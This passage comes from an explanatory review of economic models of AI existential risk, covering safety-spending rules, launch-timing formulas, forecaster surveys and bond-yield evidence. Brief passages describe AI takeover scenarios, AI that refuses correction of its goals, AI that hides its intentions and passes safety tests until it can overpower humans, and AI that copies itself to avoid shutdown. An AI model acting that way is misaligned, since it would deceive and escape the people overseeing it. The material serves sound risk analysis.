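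Jones does supply a way to turn a probability of catastrophe into a decision about whether to build AI. Alexander put that probability at 33%. With log utility, a planner who agreed would be nearly indifferent between accepting and refusing 10% growth at that risk. With $\gamma=2$, the same planner would refuse the growth, and would also refuse infinite wealth or a doubling of lifespans. Someone who put the probability at 3% would readily accept the risk for the longer lives. Two people can therefore agree about how dangerous AI is and still disagree about whether to build it, because they differ over how much a rich person gains from getting richer or over whether AI will cure diseases. Economists have evidence on the first question and some experience of judging the second.

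Jones told SIEPR that his results are neither predictive nor prescriptive. He has since moved from studying how much risk to accept to studying how much to spend on reducing it, in *How Much Should We Spend to Reduce A.I.’s Existential Risk?* (Jones 2025).

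## Models of how much to spend and how fast to go

In his paper on spending, Jones assumes that people will build advanced AI anyway and asks how much they should pay to improve the odds of survival. The paper became a chapter in a volume on transformative AI from the National Bureau of Economic Research (NBER), a leading American research network.

Jones starts with a comparison to Covid-19. Americans gave up about 4% of a year's output when faced with a mortality risk of about 0.3%, and many experts think the risk from AI is at least that high. Jones argues from this that people will sacrifice a lot to avoid a small chance of death, without claiming that 4% was the right amount.

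### The spending rule

In the model, people face a single moment of danger at the end of a period of about ten years. Until then they divide their income $y$ between consumption $c$ and safety spending $x$. The chance of extinction, $\delta(x)$, falls as they spend more. If they survive, the rest of their lives is worth $V$, and the factor $\beta$ reduces that value slightly because it comes later. The planner chooses $x$ to maximise

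$$u(c)+(1-\delta(x))\,\beta V,\qquad\text{where } c+x=y.$$

At the best choice, one more dollar of safety does exactly as much good as one more dollar of consumption. If $s$ is the share of income that goes to safety, this condition becomes

$$\frac{s}{1-s}=\eta\cdot\delta\cdot\frac{\beta V}{u'(c)\,c}.$$

The left side is the ratio of safety spending to consumption. On the right, $\eta$ is the effectiveness of spending (the percentage by which risk falls when spending rises by 1%), and $\delta$ is the risk. The last term is the value of a person's remaining life, measured in years of consumption. It is about 180 with a life worth $10 million and yearly consumption of $56,000.

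Jones first tries cautious guesses. If 1% more spending cuts the risk by 0.01%, $\eta$ is 0.01, and with a risk of 1% the ratio is

$$0.01\times1\%\times180=1.8\%.$$

Doubling any of the three numbers doubles the answer. Economists have studied the value of life for decades, and surveys at least record what experts think of the risk, but nobody has measured how effective AI safety spending is. Danial Lashkari, an economist at the Federal Reserve Bank of New York, put two question marks over the 0.01 in *Discussion of “How Much Should We Spend to Reduce AI’s Existential Risk?”* (2025), his slides for an NBER meeting.

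### From 1.8% to 15.8%

The full model replaces that guess with a curve. In the baseline, the risk starts at 1%, and spending can remove at most half of it. The first year's worth of GDP spent would remove half of that removable part, and each further year's worth would remove half of what was left of it. The planner's best choice is to spend 15.8% of GDP every year for ten years, which lowers the risk to 0.67%. At that level of spending, $\eta$ is 0.275, more than 27 times the cautious guess, which explains the much larger answer.

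Optimal spending falls to 8.3% of GDP if the starting risk is 0.5%, and to 5.9% if spending can remove only a fifth of the risk. Jones also ran the model ten million times with random inputs, including a starting risk between 0% and 2%. Optimal spending averaged 8.1% of GDP. It was at least 1% in 65% of the runs and zero in 33%.

In Jones's model, it is best to spend nothing when even the first dollar would reduce the risk too little to be worthwhile. In the baseline, removing all of the avoidable risk would be worth 60% of a year's GDP. Jones multiplies this 0.6 by 0.5, the share of the avoidable risk that spending a year's GDP would remove, and by 10, the number of years of spending. The planner spends nothing if the result is below 1. The baseline result is 3, but it falls to 0.3 if the starting risk is 0.1%, or to 0.6 if spending is instead five times less effective.

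The multiplication by ten looks like a mistake, because the equations in Jones's March 2025 draft include the safety gained from all ten years of spending but the consumption lost in only one. For someone whose life is worth $10 million, cutting the risk of death by a third of a percentage point is worth about $33,000, but spending 15.8% of an $85,000 income for ten years costs about $134,000.

Without the extra factor of ten, the baseline product is 0.3 and the planner should spend nothing. Spending would also drop to zero in most of the simulated runs. Large spending is then justified only if the risk is higher or cheaper to reduce. If the starting risk is 5%, a typical answer in a survey of AI researchers that Jones cites, optimal spending in the corrected model is about 8% of GDP a year.

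A smaller version of the cautious example is still defensible, at about $1,000 per person in total, or $34 billion a year for the United States over ten years. Growiec and Prettner cite an estimate that the world spent about $50 million on reducing catastrophic risks from AI in 2020, though the field has grown since then. Jones told Gilson (2026), who interviewed him for Stanford's business school, that "the right number is way bigger than anything we're spending now". That claim is easier to defend than the specific figures of 8% or 15.8%.

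### Leaving out future generations

In all of these figures, $V$ is the value of the remaining lives of people alive today. Jones can leave out future people because a 1% chance of losing a $10 million life is already an expected loss of $100,000 per person. In a variation where the planner also cares about one future generation the size of today's population, the baseline optimum rises from 15.8% to 29.5%.

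Shulman and Thornley, in *Longtermism's Limited Role*, make a similar argument about catastrophes in general, including nuclear war and pandemics. They argue that ordinary cost-benefit analysis, which governments already use for road safety and pollution, implies that governments should spend much more on preventing catastrophes. This argument doesn't depend on longtermism, the view that the welfare of people in the far future should weigh heavily in what we do now. They think one prominent longtermist argument goes too far for a democratic government to adopt as policy, because it implies that people today should reduce existential risk even if they have to make extreme sacrifices.

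This makes the argument acceptable to an economist who discounts the far future heavily. In Jones's model, though, the correction makes the result depend more on future people. At a starting risk of 1%, a planner who counts only people alive today should spend nothing, while one who also counts a single future generation should spend a few percent of GDP a year.

### What people pay to stop asteroids

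In *Existential AI risk*, a comment in the NBER volume, the Yale economist Judith Chevalier (2025) finds Jones's main conclusion "incontrovertible" but doubts that his benchmarks apply to AI risk. She notes that people who stayed at home during the pandemic mostly protected themselves, and a government that paid for vaccines could give them to its own citizens first. A country that prevents human extinction, however, protects everyone, including countries that paid nothing. Chevalier also questions whether extinction should be valued as a sum of individual deaths, as Jones does.

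Chevalier therefore looked at what governments pay to prevent asteroid strikes, which could also kill everyone. In 2022 NASA crashed a spacecraft into a harmless asteroid and changed its path. Chevalier puts the yearly chance of an asteroid disaster fatal to the United States, or to a large part of it, at about 2.4 in a million, and guesses that the American programme has halved it. Over ten years, that saves about 4,000 lives on average, at a generously estimated cost of $3 billion. This spending implies a value of about $0.75 million per American life, a tenth of the $7.5 million that Jones uses for people ten years from now.

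Chevalier suggests that people may care less about extinction than about the same number of separate deaths, or may be bad at judging tiny risks. The asteroid figures fit either explanation. In a 2023 poll, only 9% of Americans thought NASA shouldn't defend against asteroids, so the low spending doesn't reflect public opposition. Still, such low spending makes it hard to believe that governments will soon spend several percent of GDP to prevent an AI catastrophe, since nobody can calculate its probability from telescope data, as they can for an asteroid strike.

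Chevalier also expects other countries to free-ride on American safety research. If the United States restricted AI development instead, poorer countries with more to gain from growth might speed up their own. Lashkari questions whether spending and speed are separate choices, since most proposals for making AI safer would also affect how it develops.

### Getting through the danger quickly

Trammell and Aschenbrenner model their objection that a halt is not safe. The model centres on the hazard rate, the chance per year of an existential catastrophe. In the simplest version, this rate depends only on how advanced technology is. The area under a graph of the hazard rate over time, $X$, measures total risk, and the chance that civilisation survives indefinitely is $e^{-X}$.

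Faster growth takes civilisation through the same stages in less time. If the next stage carries a 0.5% risk of catastrophe each year, the chance of getting through it is 82% if it lasts forty years and 90% if it lasts twenty.

In this model, stagnation eventually leads to catastrophe because the hazard never goes away. Even at 0.1% a year, the chance of surviving ten thousand years is about one in 22,000. Trammell and Aschenbrenner imagine a disaster that returns the world to its condition in 1924. The hazard might be lower for a while, but people would then have to live through the nuclear standoffs again.

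The argument works only if the hazard eventually falls towards zero. Otherwise, catastrophe is certain at any speed. The philosopher David Thorstad has objected that people who claim we live in a temporary "time of perils" usually offer little defence of that claim. Trammell and Aschenbrenner defend it by arguing that people give up more consumption for safety as they get richer, which is the same mechanism that made Jones's richer planners more cautious.

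They write the hazard as

$$\delta=\bar\delta A^a x^b,\qquad b>a>0,$$

where $A$ is the level of technology and $x$ is now the share of potential output that people consume rather than sacrifice for safety. Better technology raises the hazard if $x$ stays the same. But if utility is curved enough, the planner lowers $x$ so fast that the hazard first rises and then falls. Economists call a curve of this shape a Kuznets curve, after Simon Kuznets, who thought inequality followed one as countries developed. Thorstad had criticised an earlier version in which, as the forum post *Summary: High risk, low reward* explains, danger came from consumption rather than technology. In the new formula, technology raises the hazard directly.

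This supports faster progress in general, but gives much less support to faster progress in AI, because the result covers an acceleration of everything that affects risk, including vaccines, safety research and good policy. Trammell and Aschenbrenner give an example in which only the dangerous technology speeds up. The hazard is $A_t/(1+t)^2$, where $A_t$ is the level of technology and the denominator represents safety measures that improve with time, however fast technology grows. If technology grows as $(1+t)^{0.5}$, the hazard summed over all time is 2 and the chance of survival is 14%. If it grows as $(1+t)^{1.5}$, the sum is infinite and the chance of survival is zero.

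The type of risk also matters. State risk comes from living with a technology, such as nuclear weapons, and spending less time in that state reduces it. Transition risk comes from developing something new. If each invention is like one pull of the trigger in Russian roulette, pulling it sooner doesn't change the odds, but stopping improves them. According to a passage from the newest version, quoted in 2PM's *Strategy* (2026), faster growth raises transition risk if the hazard rises more than proportionally with the rate of experimentation. The safest growth rate may then be finite, but it stays above zero as long as there is any state risk.

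2PM drew the lesson that "time itself becomes dangerous" once any risk exists. That is right about state risk, but building the first superintelligence looks much more like a transition, and hurrying it may make it more dangerous.

### Harm that cannot be undone

Daron Acemoglu and Todd Lensman reach a more cautious conclusion in *Regulating Transformative Technologies* (2024). As Jones summarises it, delaying adoption of a technology with large costs and benefits can be best if the costs are irreversible. Lashkari cites the same work to point out that Jones's one-period model leaves out how adoption and information about a likely disaster unfold together over time.

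A small example shows why irreversibility favours waiting. Suppose a technology has an 80% chance of being safe, with a gain of 1 every year, and a 20% chance of being harmful, with a loss of 3 every year. Everyone will know which it is in a year. At a 5% discount rate, the gain is worth 20 in total and the loss, if permanent, totals 60.

If society can abandon a harmful technology after a year, adopting at once is worth about 15.4 and waiting is worth 15.2, so adopting at once is slightly better. If the harm is permanent, adopting at once is worth only $0.8\times20-0.2\times60=4$, while waiting is still worth 15.2 because a society that waits never adopts the harmful version. The probabilities and yearly amounts are the same in both cases, so the difference comes entirely from whether society can reverse its decision.

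Extinction is the extreme case of irreversible harm, but the argument for waiting also depends on people learning something in the meantime. Nobody can learn about extinction by observing it, so the information has to come from tests, smaller accidents or the behaviour of weaker systems. If a dangerous AI behaves well until it is strong enough to overpower humans, as Bostrom feared, its makers might learn very little from watching it for a year.

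### Growth that depends on a takeover

Growiec and Prettner give more attention than Jones to how AI would cause a catastrophe. They assume that very fast growth requires an AI takeover, in which machines make the most important decisions and people can't interfere. As long as humans approve every major decision, they slow everything else down. In their calculations, the economy grows by 1.75% a year without a takeover and might grow by 20% or 30% with one.

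Four probabilities determine the outcome. Transformative AI arrives with probability $p_1$ and then takes over with probability $p_2$. Its goals are wrong from the start with probability $p_3$. If they start out right, there is still a probability $p_4$ that the AI is not corrigible, meaning that it will not let its goals change when they turn out to be mistaken. The chance of doom is

$$p_1p_2p_3+p_1p_2(1-p_3)p_4.$$

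Setting all four to 50% gives 19%. Growiec and Prettner offer such values only as illustrations and don't try to estimate the true ones.

The scenarios differ in when and how people die. An AI that doesn't care about people might kill them at once by taking the energy and materials they need. Another might maximise most of what people value but leave out something essential, such as breathable air, and do no harm until it learns to produce the rest without breathable air. A third might pursue growth whose side effects build up slowly, and refuse to change course when people notice. People could also come to depend on an AI that one day stops working.

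The planner accepts more risk when extinction would come later. It accepts at most a 0.28% risk of immediate extinction, but about a 1.2% risk of an AI that cannot correct its goals and kills everyone after fifty years. The limit is higher because people enjoy fifty years of growth first and the planner discounts what comes later. If the yearly hazard keeps rising as consumption grows, the planner practically never accepts the AI.

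The result depends heavily on the assumption about takeovers. Someone who thinks people could stay in charge and still enjoy 10% growth would see a third option, with most of the useful wealth and much less of the risk. Extra wealth adds little to utility when risk aversion is above 1, so a planner with that option would have almost no reason to accept a takeover.

Growiec and Prettner also calculate that, with log utility, the planner would give up to 87.5% of consumption every year forever to avoid a 10% chance of immediate extinction. The figure is this high partly because the calculation assumes that 30% growth never ends, but it would still be about 66% with no growth. They conclude that underinvestment in AI safety is "colossal".

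These figures measure how much safety is worth, but the calculation has no counterpart to Jones's $\eta$, so it can't show how much safety a given amount of spending would buy. Someone might be willing to give up most of their income to cure a disease and still be right to spend nothing on a treatment that doesn't work.

### When to launch

Other models concern when to launch superintelligence, which they treat as a single event. In *How Do AI Timelines Affect Existential Risk?*, McAleese (2022) describes the basic trade-off. Delay gives people more time to work on alignment but also prolongs their exposure to dangers that a superintelligence might remove, such as engineered pandemics. Delay therefore tends to reduce total risk if the risk from AI is high compared with all other risks combined.

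Binder (2021), in *A simple model of AGI deployment risk*, turned a similar trade-off into mathematics. Let $p$ be the chance that a launch today ends in catastrophe, and suppose that safety research reduces it by a fraction $k$ each year. Let $m$ be the yearly chance that some other disaster strikes while people wait. Another year of waiting raises the chance of a successful launch by about $kp$, but puts at risk the chance of success that people already have, at a cost of $m(1-p)$. The best time to launch is when the two are equal, which happens when

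$$p^*=\frac{m}{k+m}.$$

If safety research cuts the risk from AI by 5% a year and other existential risks are 0.1% a year, people should launch the AI when its risk has fallen to about 2%. Binder was surprised by how easily a risk of a few percent could be a rational gamble.

Bostrom gets much larger numbers because he counts the deaths of individuals, not just the end of humanity. People alive today have about 40 years left on average. If superintelligence kept everyone as healthy as a 20-year-old, life expectancy would be about 1,400 years. A choice between launching now and never launching then favours launching whenever

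$$(1-p)\times1400>40,$$

which holds for any risk of catastrophe below about 97%.

Few people would accept that gamble if they could wait for better odds, so Bostrom adds safety research. His model then works much like Binder's, except that $m$ is the ordinary death rate, about 2.5% a year. Suppose a launch today would carry a 50% risk. If research reduces that risk by 10% a year, the best delay is about nine years. If research reduces it by half or more each year, the best delay is less than five years. If research reduces it by only 2% a year, waiting loses more lives than it saves, so it is best to launch at once. The best delay is longest when research progresses at a moderate pace.

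A 3% discount rate lengthens the best delay, because it gives less weight to the centuries of extra life and nearly full weight to the risk of dying soon. But if life after a successful launch would be much better as well as longer, discounting can favour an earlier launch. People who are old or seriously ill also lose more by waiting than people who are young and comfortable.

In Bostrom's more detailed models, safety research can speed up once the dangerous system exists and researchers can study it directly. The best plan is then often to develop the system quickly and pause before releasing it, usually for a few months to a few years. In one version, researchers also test the system as they improve it, and the planner launches early if it passes and waits if it keeps failing. This is the same reason for delay as in the irreversible-harm example, with the same weakness. Bostrom assumes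 that a dangerous system usually fails the tests, but one that hides its intentions could pass them.

In *Full speed ahead*, the mathematician Olle Häggström read Bostrom's paper as a case for rushing ahead. He called that position "abhorrent" in present circumstances, thinking partly of his own chances of living from 58 to 65. Bostrom advised readers not to fixate on the numbers. He had planned a second analysis from the standpoint of reducing existential risk, but set it aside as work that might never get done. In reply to a critic, he wrote that he would not, all things considered, endorse counting only existing people.

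### Why the answers differ

Binder's formula allows a direct comparison of these positions. The table gives the risk of catastrophe at which people should stop waiting and launch.

| What people lose by waiting | Risk falls 2% a year | Risk falls 10% a year | Risk falls 50% a year |
|---|---|---|---|
| Natural extinction risk, 1 in 870,000 a year | 0.006% | 0.001% | 0.0002% |
| All other existential risks, if 0.1% a year | 4.8% | 1.0% | 0.2% |
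| Ordinary deaths, 2.5% a year | 56% | 20% | 4.8% |

The top row uses an upper estimate of natural risk that Trammell and Aschenbrenner cite. It suits someone who cares only about humanity's long-term survival and thinks that a world without superintelligence would otherwise be safe. The bottom row suits someone who cares only about people alive today. Even if the two agree on everything about AI, including the rate of safety progress, the first would wait until the risk is 0.001% and the second would launch at 20%, so the risks they accept differ by a factor of about 17,000.

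Trammell and Aschenbrenner agree with the first person about what matters but dispute that the world is safe while it waits, so they belong one row down. Bostrom has held positions in more than one row. In 2003 he argued that if what matters is all the people who could ever live, even a very long delay can be worthwhile if it lowers existential risk.

The models also differ in the benefits they assign to a successful launch. In Growiec and Prettner's model, the benefit is faster growth in consumption, and with risk aversion above 1, extra consumption soon adds little to welfare. In Bostrom's model, people gain 1,360 years of life. An economist who doubts that AI will cure ageing should therefore accept much less risk than Bostrom does, even if they agree about whose welfare counts.

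All of these calculations assume that a single planner makes the decision. Gilson reports Jones's view that the AI labs are in a prisoner's dilemma, where each one races because the others will race anyway. A lab that slows down alone may not delay the launch at all, so it sees little benefit in waiting.

In Binder's formula, the risk at which people should launch does not depend on the starting risk, so a discovery that makes AI safer today may bring the launch forward without making it any safer. Suppose people count only ordinary deaths, and research reduces the risk by 5% a year. They should launch when the chance that AI will kill them falls to 33%. If it starts at 80%, they wait about seventeen and a half years. If a breakthrough halves the starting risk to 40%, they wait less than four years and still launch at 33%. For a similar reason, Binder warned that spreading safety techniques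 may not always reduce existential risk, since people who value mainly their own survival will accept larger gambles.

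## Surveys and bond prices as evidence of what economists and investors expect

The models of Jones, Binder and others depend on how much faster the economy would grow with advanced AI and how likely that AI is to kill everyone. Nobody can calculate either number, and the modellers mostly chose illustrative values. Other researchers have looked for better values by asking people for forecasts or by inferring investors' expectations from the prices of long-term government bonds.

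### Growth forecasts from 69 economists

*Forecasting the Economic Effects of AI* (Karger, Kuusela and colleagues, 2026) surveyed 69 economists, 52 AI experts from companies and policy organisations, 38 superforecasters (people with outstanding records in forecasting tournaments) and 401 members of the public between October 2025 and February 2026. The survey took about eight hours to complete, and the organisers paid the experts $100 an hour.

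Respondents first gave probabilities to slow, moderate and rapid scenarios for what AI will be able to do by the end of 2030. In the slow scenario, AI can do half of the freelance programming jobs that take an experienced person a day. In the rapid one, it surpasses people at most mental and physical tasks, shortens years of research to months or days, and controls robots that can help in any home or factory. An ability counted only if the AI was as cheap and reliable as a person. On average, the economists gave 39% to the slow scenario, 47% to the moderate one and 14% to the rapid one.

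They then forecast the yearly growth of US GDP, first taking everything into account and then assuming the rapid scenario. These are the medians:

| Group | 2025–29 | 2025–29, if rapid | 2045–49 | 2045–49, if rapid |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Economists | 2.5% | 3.3% | 2.5% | 3.5% |
| AI experts | 2.5% | 3.7% | 3.0% | 5.3% |
| Superforecasters | 2.5% | 3.7% | 2.5% | 4.0% |
| General public | 2.4% | 3.5% | 2.8% | 4.5% |

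The economists attributed their modest forecasts mainly to the slow spread of new technology. Electricity, cars and personal computers all took decades to affect productivity. They also mentioned ageing populations, trade wars and shortages of energy and chips.

Slow adoption explains the forecasts for this decade better than it explains the 3.5% forecast for 2045–49. In the rapid scenario, machines that outdo people at most tasks exist by 2030, so firms would have had about fifteen years to adopt them by then. The median economist still expects slower growth than the 4.06% a year that America averaged from 1951 to 1973. But the economists were uncertain, and their low and high estimates for growth in that scenario were typically 1% and 7%.

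Karger and colleagues conclude that experts disagree about long-run growth mainly because they disagree about what very capable AI would do to the economy, and less because they disagree about how soon it will arrive.

The sample has weaknesses. The economists who took part were younger, more European and less often cited than those invited, and only two of the 69 came from a pool of well-known economists that included Nobel laureates. Weighting the answers by experience and region changed the results little. Other polls gave similar but less precise results. Most of the leading American economists on the University of Chicago's Clark Center panel agreed that AI will raise productivity but were unsure by how much. The Forecasting Research Institute, which helped run the 2026 survey, also has a standing panel of economists, computer scientists and others. The institute's *Experts Forecast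 Rapid AI Progress Could Bring Health and Wealth Without Happiness* reports that this panel expected rapid progress to double growth in advanced economies.

The 2026 survey's questions covered growth, work, inequality and policy, but not the chance of a catastrophe. In explaining their forecasts, some economists still listed existential risk, alongside social unrest, as something that might hold down GDP.

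### From 0.07 points to explosive growth

Published forecasts differ far more than the survey's medians. Daron Acemoglu, who won the Nobel prize in economics in 2024, estimated that year that AI would add only about 0.07 percentage points a year to productivity growth in the near term. He worked out which tasks AI can profitably take over and how much money it saves on each. If AI takes over tasks worth 5% of the economy and does them 14% more cheaply, output rises by 0.7% in total, or 0.07 points a year for ten years. Acemoglu's figure is low because he thinks most of the tasks within AI's reach are of little value, or that AI can't yet do them reliably.

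At the other extreme, the economist Anton Korinek has modelled an economy with human-level AI in which productivity grows by more than 18% a year. Ege Erdil and Tamay Besiroglu reviewed the arguments for explosive growth, meaning growth far above anything in recent history. They thought it about as likely as not by 2100 if people build AI that can replace human labour across the board. A common benchmark for explosive growth is 30% a year, which would make an economy almost fourteen times larger in a decade, compared with Acemoglu's estimate that AI would make it 0.7% larger than it would otherwise have been.

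These forecasts are about different kinds of AI. Acemoglu considers systems like today's, used for the tasks they can already do. The models of explosive growth start with AI that does nearly all work, including the research that produces better AI.

The chance of an AI catastrophe is the chance that people build a sufficiently powerful AI, multiplied by the chance that such an AI would cause a catastrophe. An economist who has only the weaker machine in mind may take the first chance to be close to zero, which makes the product close to zero too, and never consider alignment or power-seeking. But a ten-year forecast for office software is only weak evidence about whether people will build a sufficiently powerful AI in later decades, and it is no evidence about whether such an AI would cause a catastrophe.

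Economists have often been more doubtful than AI researchers about the first factor, AI capability. Chow, Halperin and Mazlish (2023), in *Transformative AI, existential risk, and asset pricing*, cite a survey in which the median AI researcher expected human-level machine intelligence before 2050 and the median economist expected it after 2070, though the answers changed with the wording of the question. But economists in the 2026 survey put a 61% probability on moderate or rapid progress within five years, so doubt about capability now explains less of their calm.

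### What forecasters expect when asked about extinction

A 2022 forecasting tournament gives a rough idea of how much such doubt matters. From June to October, just before the release of ChatGPT, the Forecasting Research Institute had 89 superforecasters and 80 experts on various dangers estimate the risks to humanity, argue about them in teams and revise their answers. Rose Hadshar wrote up the results on AI with the institute. The median superforecaster put the chance that AI would cause the deaths of more than 10% of humanity within a five-year period before 2100 at 2.13%, and the median AI expert put it at 12%. For AI causing human extinction by 2100, defined as reducing the population below 5,000, the medians were 0.38% and 3%.

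In a survey of machine learning researchers the same year, the median respondent gave a 10% chance that human-level AI would lead to human extinction or "similarly permanent and severe disempowerment". That question was broader because it also covered outcomes in which people survive but lose control of their future.

After the tournament, the organisers asked participants to suppose that artificial general intelligence, defined as cheap AI that can fully replace human labour or transform the economy as deeply, arrives by 2070. Among those who answered, the superforecasters' median for extinction by 2100 rose from 0.225% to 1%, and the AI experts' rose from 2% to 6%. Doubt that AI would become this capable by 2070 had therefore lowered both groups' estimates, especially the superforecasters'. But it explains only a small part of their disagreement, because the experts' figure was about nine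 times the superforecasters' before the assumption and still six times afterwards. The sceptics in the tournament also doubted that an AI could manage the logistics of killing everyone. They argued that millions of people live in remote places, and that an AI would have little reason to spend the considerable resources needed to hunt them down.

Nobody can score these forecasts until 2100. Instead, the organisers rewarded people for correctly predicting other participants' answers. Those who did this best also gave lower estimates of the risk. That may be a sign of good judgement, but Hadshar points out that superforecasters outscored the experts only because they were better at predicting one another, and they are a small group who often discuss forecasts together. Despite their low estimates, superforecasters gave AI the largest share when asked how to divide an extra $10,000 among efforts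 to reduce existential risks.

In April and May 2023, the Forecasting Research Institute followed up with an adversarial collaboration, in which the two sides worked together to find out why they disagreed. Eleven worried experts and eleven sceptics, nine of them superforecasters, read each other's material and argued online and in video calls. The median sceptic spent 80 hours on the project. By the end, the worried group's median probability of an existential catastrophe by 2100 had fallen from 25% to 20%, and the sceptics' had risen from 0.10% to 0.12%.

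The participants also looked for cruxes (questions whose answers would change their minds) that would be settled by 2030. One of the best was whether METR, an organisation that tests AI systems for dangerous abilities, or a similar group would find that an AI could copy itself and avoid shutdown. On average, they expected the answer to close only about 5% of the gap between the two sides.

The near-term economic effects of AI were a weak crux, meaning that learning them would do little to change either side's view of the chance of catastrophe. The sceptics would not be much more alarmed if the economy boomed by 2030, and steady growth of 2.5% would do little to reassure the worried. The disagreement would therefore largely remain even if the economists in the 2026 survey turn out to be right about this decade.

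Both sides expected capable AI to arrive. The median sceptic gave a 90% chance that by 2100 AI would outperform people at mental work in more than 95% of economically relevant fields, and the median worried participant gave 88%. They differed on when AI would replace humans as the main force shaping the future. The worried group's median answer was 2045, and the sceptics' was 2450. The sceptics thus expected very capable AI to exist for centuries without displacing humans in that role. The median economist similarly expects it to exist for fifteen years without raising growth above 3.5%.

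The sceptics also distrusted theoretical arguments with many steps, and wanted to see an AI display the dangerous behaviour. A reader who commented on the results agreed with them, writing that a long argument is probably not good enough if it fails to persuade intelligent people with good forecasting records. The reader compared the case for AI risk to academic philosophy, where arguments with plausible premises constantly fail to persuade the field. But superforecasters earned their records mostly on political and economic questions with short deadlines, and it is unclear how far that skill carries over to an event with no precedent.

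### How extinction could raise interest rates

Unlike survey respondents, investors lose money when their forecasts are wrong. Chow, Halperin and Mazlish therefore proposed looking at long-term real interest rates, the returns lenders earn after inflation. They set out the idea in a forum post in January 2023 and later turned it into an academic paper.

Consider someone deciding whether to save one more dollar for a year at a real interest rate of $r$. The dollar grows to $e^{r}$ dollars. Impatience reduces its value to the saver by a factor of $e^{-\rho}$. If consumption grows at a rate $g$, the saver will be richer and value each dollar less, by a factor of $e^{-\gamma g}$, where $\gamma$ is the risk aversion coefficient. And if there is a yearly extinction hazard of $h$, the saver will be alive to spend the money with probability $e^{-h}$. Saving just breaks even when these factors multiply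 to 1, which gives

$$r=\rho+\gamma g+h.$$

Suppose $\rho$ is 1% and $\gamma$ is 1. With growth of 2% and no risk of extinction, the interest rate should be 3%. If everyone expects AI to raise growth to 30%, the rate should be 31%. If growth stays at 2% but people expect a 5% yearly risk of extinction, the rate should be 8%. People who expect to become much richer or to die soon have little reason to save, so borrowers have to offer them higher interest.

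In reality, investors would be uncertain. In the original post, Chow, Halperin and Mazlish supposed that transformative AI has a 2% chance of arriving in each year until 2030, rising in steps to 4% a year. They gave it a 15% chance of killing everyone when it arrives and assumed that it would otherwise raise growth to 30%. In their model, these assumptions raise the thirty-year real interest rate from 2.8% to 5.9%. The actual American rate at the end of 2022 was 1.6%.

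The interest rate comes out almost the same whether the AI always kills everyone (6.3%) or never does (5.8%). Under the assumed yearly chances, there is a 37% probability that no transformative AI arrives within thirty years. If its arrival always means extinction, a lender can use the repayment only in those 37% of cases, and so needs about 2.7 times as much money at the end. Over thirty years that adds about 3.4% a year, which raises the rate from 2.8% to 6.3%. If the AI brings riches, the lender is repaid but hardly needs the money. After fifteen years of 30% growth, an extra dollar is worth a fiftieth as much to them. The rate can therefore indicate when investors expect transformative AI, but not whether they expect to survive it.

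A 50% chance of transformative AI within five years would have added 13 percentage points to the thirty-year rate, and the same chance within ten years would have added 6.5. Real rates had never exceeded 5% in the data examined by Chow and colleagues. They concluded that either transformative AI was probably decades away or investors were making an enormous mistake.

Some evidence supports the link between growth and interest rates. In America, Britain, Australia and Canada, higher real rates on inflation-protected bonds have tended to precede faster growth over the following ten years or more. Chow and colleagues also used forecasts from 89 countries and found that long-term rates rise when forecasters expect more growth.

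There is much less evidence about extinction, since no economy has faced a measurable change in that risk. The best available studies concern individuals. When a new AIDS treatment lengthened lives in Malawi, people saved more and spent more on education. People who learn early that they carry the gene for Huntington's disease, which shortens life, are 30 percentage points less likely to finish college. These findings support the idea that people invest less when they expect to die sooner, but nobody has observed how a danger to everyone at once affects interest rates.

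### Bond yields when new models come out

A direct test is to see how government bond yields, the returns that buyers earn at current prices, change when news about AI arrives. *Do Markets Believe in Transformative AI?* (Andrews and Farboodi, 2025) does this for releases of AI models. An expanded version from July 2026 covers 30 dates between November 2022 and December 2025 on which OpenAI, Anthropic, Google or xAI released a major model. Yields fell, by more than 0.1 percentage points on some bonds, and stayed lower for about six weeks. They should rise if such releases make investors expect faster growth or a greater danger of extinction.

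To check whether this was chance, Andrews and Farboodi drew 5,000 sets of random dates from the same years. With a window of fifteen trading days on either side of each date, only 3.9% of the random sets showed a change as large, after a correction for testing many bonds. With a window of thirty days, the figure was 13.2%, too high to rule out chance. They then split the releases by whether forecasts on Metaculus, a prediction website, had moved the arrival of general AI closer or further away. Yields fell mainly around the 17 releases where the forecast date had moved closer, and the figures for those were 0.7% with the shorter window and 4.0% with the longer one. Yields did not change reliably around the other 13.

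Taken literally, the interest-rate rule gives two odd explanations for this. With a risk aversion of 2, the average release would have lowered either expected annual growth by 0.049 percentage points or investors' estimate of the yearly chance of an extreme outcome (extinction or limitless plenty) by 0.098 points. Over 30 releases, these falls add up to 1.47 points and 2.9 points. The first explanation would have left investors in late 2025 expecting hardly any growth, when most professional forecasters expected about 2%. The second requires investors to have believed in 2022 that the yearly chance of an extreme outcome was at least 2.9%, and real interest rates were much too low for that.

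The price of long-term ordinary government bonds moved relative to that of inflation-protected ones, which is also direct evidence against the second explanation. Neither kind of bond has any value to people who are dead or who already have everything they want, so a change in the chance of either outcome should not affect their relative price.

Economists have proposed several other reasons why good news about AI might lower yields. One is that AI enriches shareholders but threatens the wages of the more cautious people who buy government bonds, so they save more. Caleb Maresca built a model of this kind in 2026. He had modelled the opposite effect in *Strategic Wealth Accumulation Under Transformative AI Expectations* (2025). In that earlier model, households expect control of future AI labour to go to whoever is wealthiest when it arrives, so they compete to build up wealth beforehand.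 Interest rates rise to between 10% and 16%, compared with about 3% without the competition. Both models assume that people expect transformative AI, so whether rates rise or fall depends on how people expect the gains to be shared.

Another possibility is that the rich save much of what they gain from an AI boom, and their savings push rates down. A third explanation, which Hanno Lustig, Kung and Paron argue for in *U.S. Treasury Investors' Massive Bet on AI*, is that faster growth would improve the American government's finances and so make its debt safer. If so, insurance against an American default should become cheaper around the releases, but Andrews and Farboodi found no clear pattern of that kind.

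In *Market Beliefs about Open vs. Closed AI* (2025), Daniel Björkegren found that bond yields fall when a company releases an AI model that it keeps under its own control, but rise when it releases one that anyone can download. Investors' expectations about who will profit from AI may explain this better than their expectations about whether humanity will survive it.

People have drawn opposite conclusions from these results. A post on Cowen's blog took the 2025 version's title, *Do Markets Believe in Transformative AI?* (2025), and answered "No". In the 2026 version, Andrews and Farboodi conclude that investors do take the possibility seriously, because news about AI moves the price of bonds that have no direct connection with it. But the share price of Nvidia, which sells chips to several of the labs, showed no lasting response to the same releases. This is a reason to be cautious about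 how much news the releases contained.

By the spring of 2026, the large rise in interest rates that the rule predicts had still not happened. In the Mercatus Center interview *Basil Halperin on Macroeconomic Policy in an Age of Transformative AI* (2026), recorded on 31 March, Halperin discussed why Silicon Valley's growth expectations were not yet reflected in interest rates.

### What bond prices can miss

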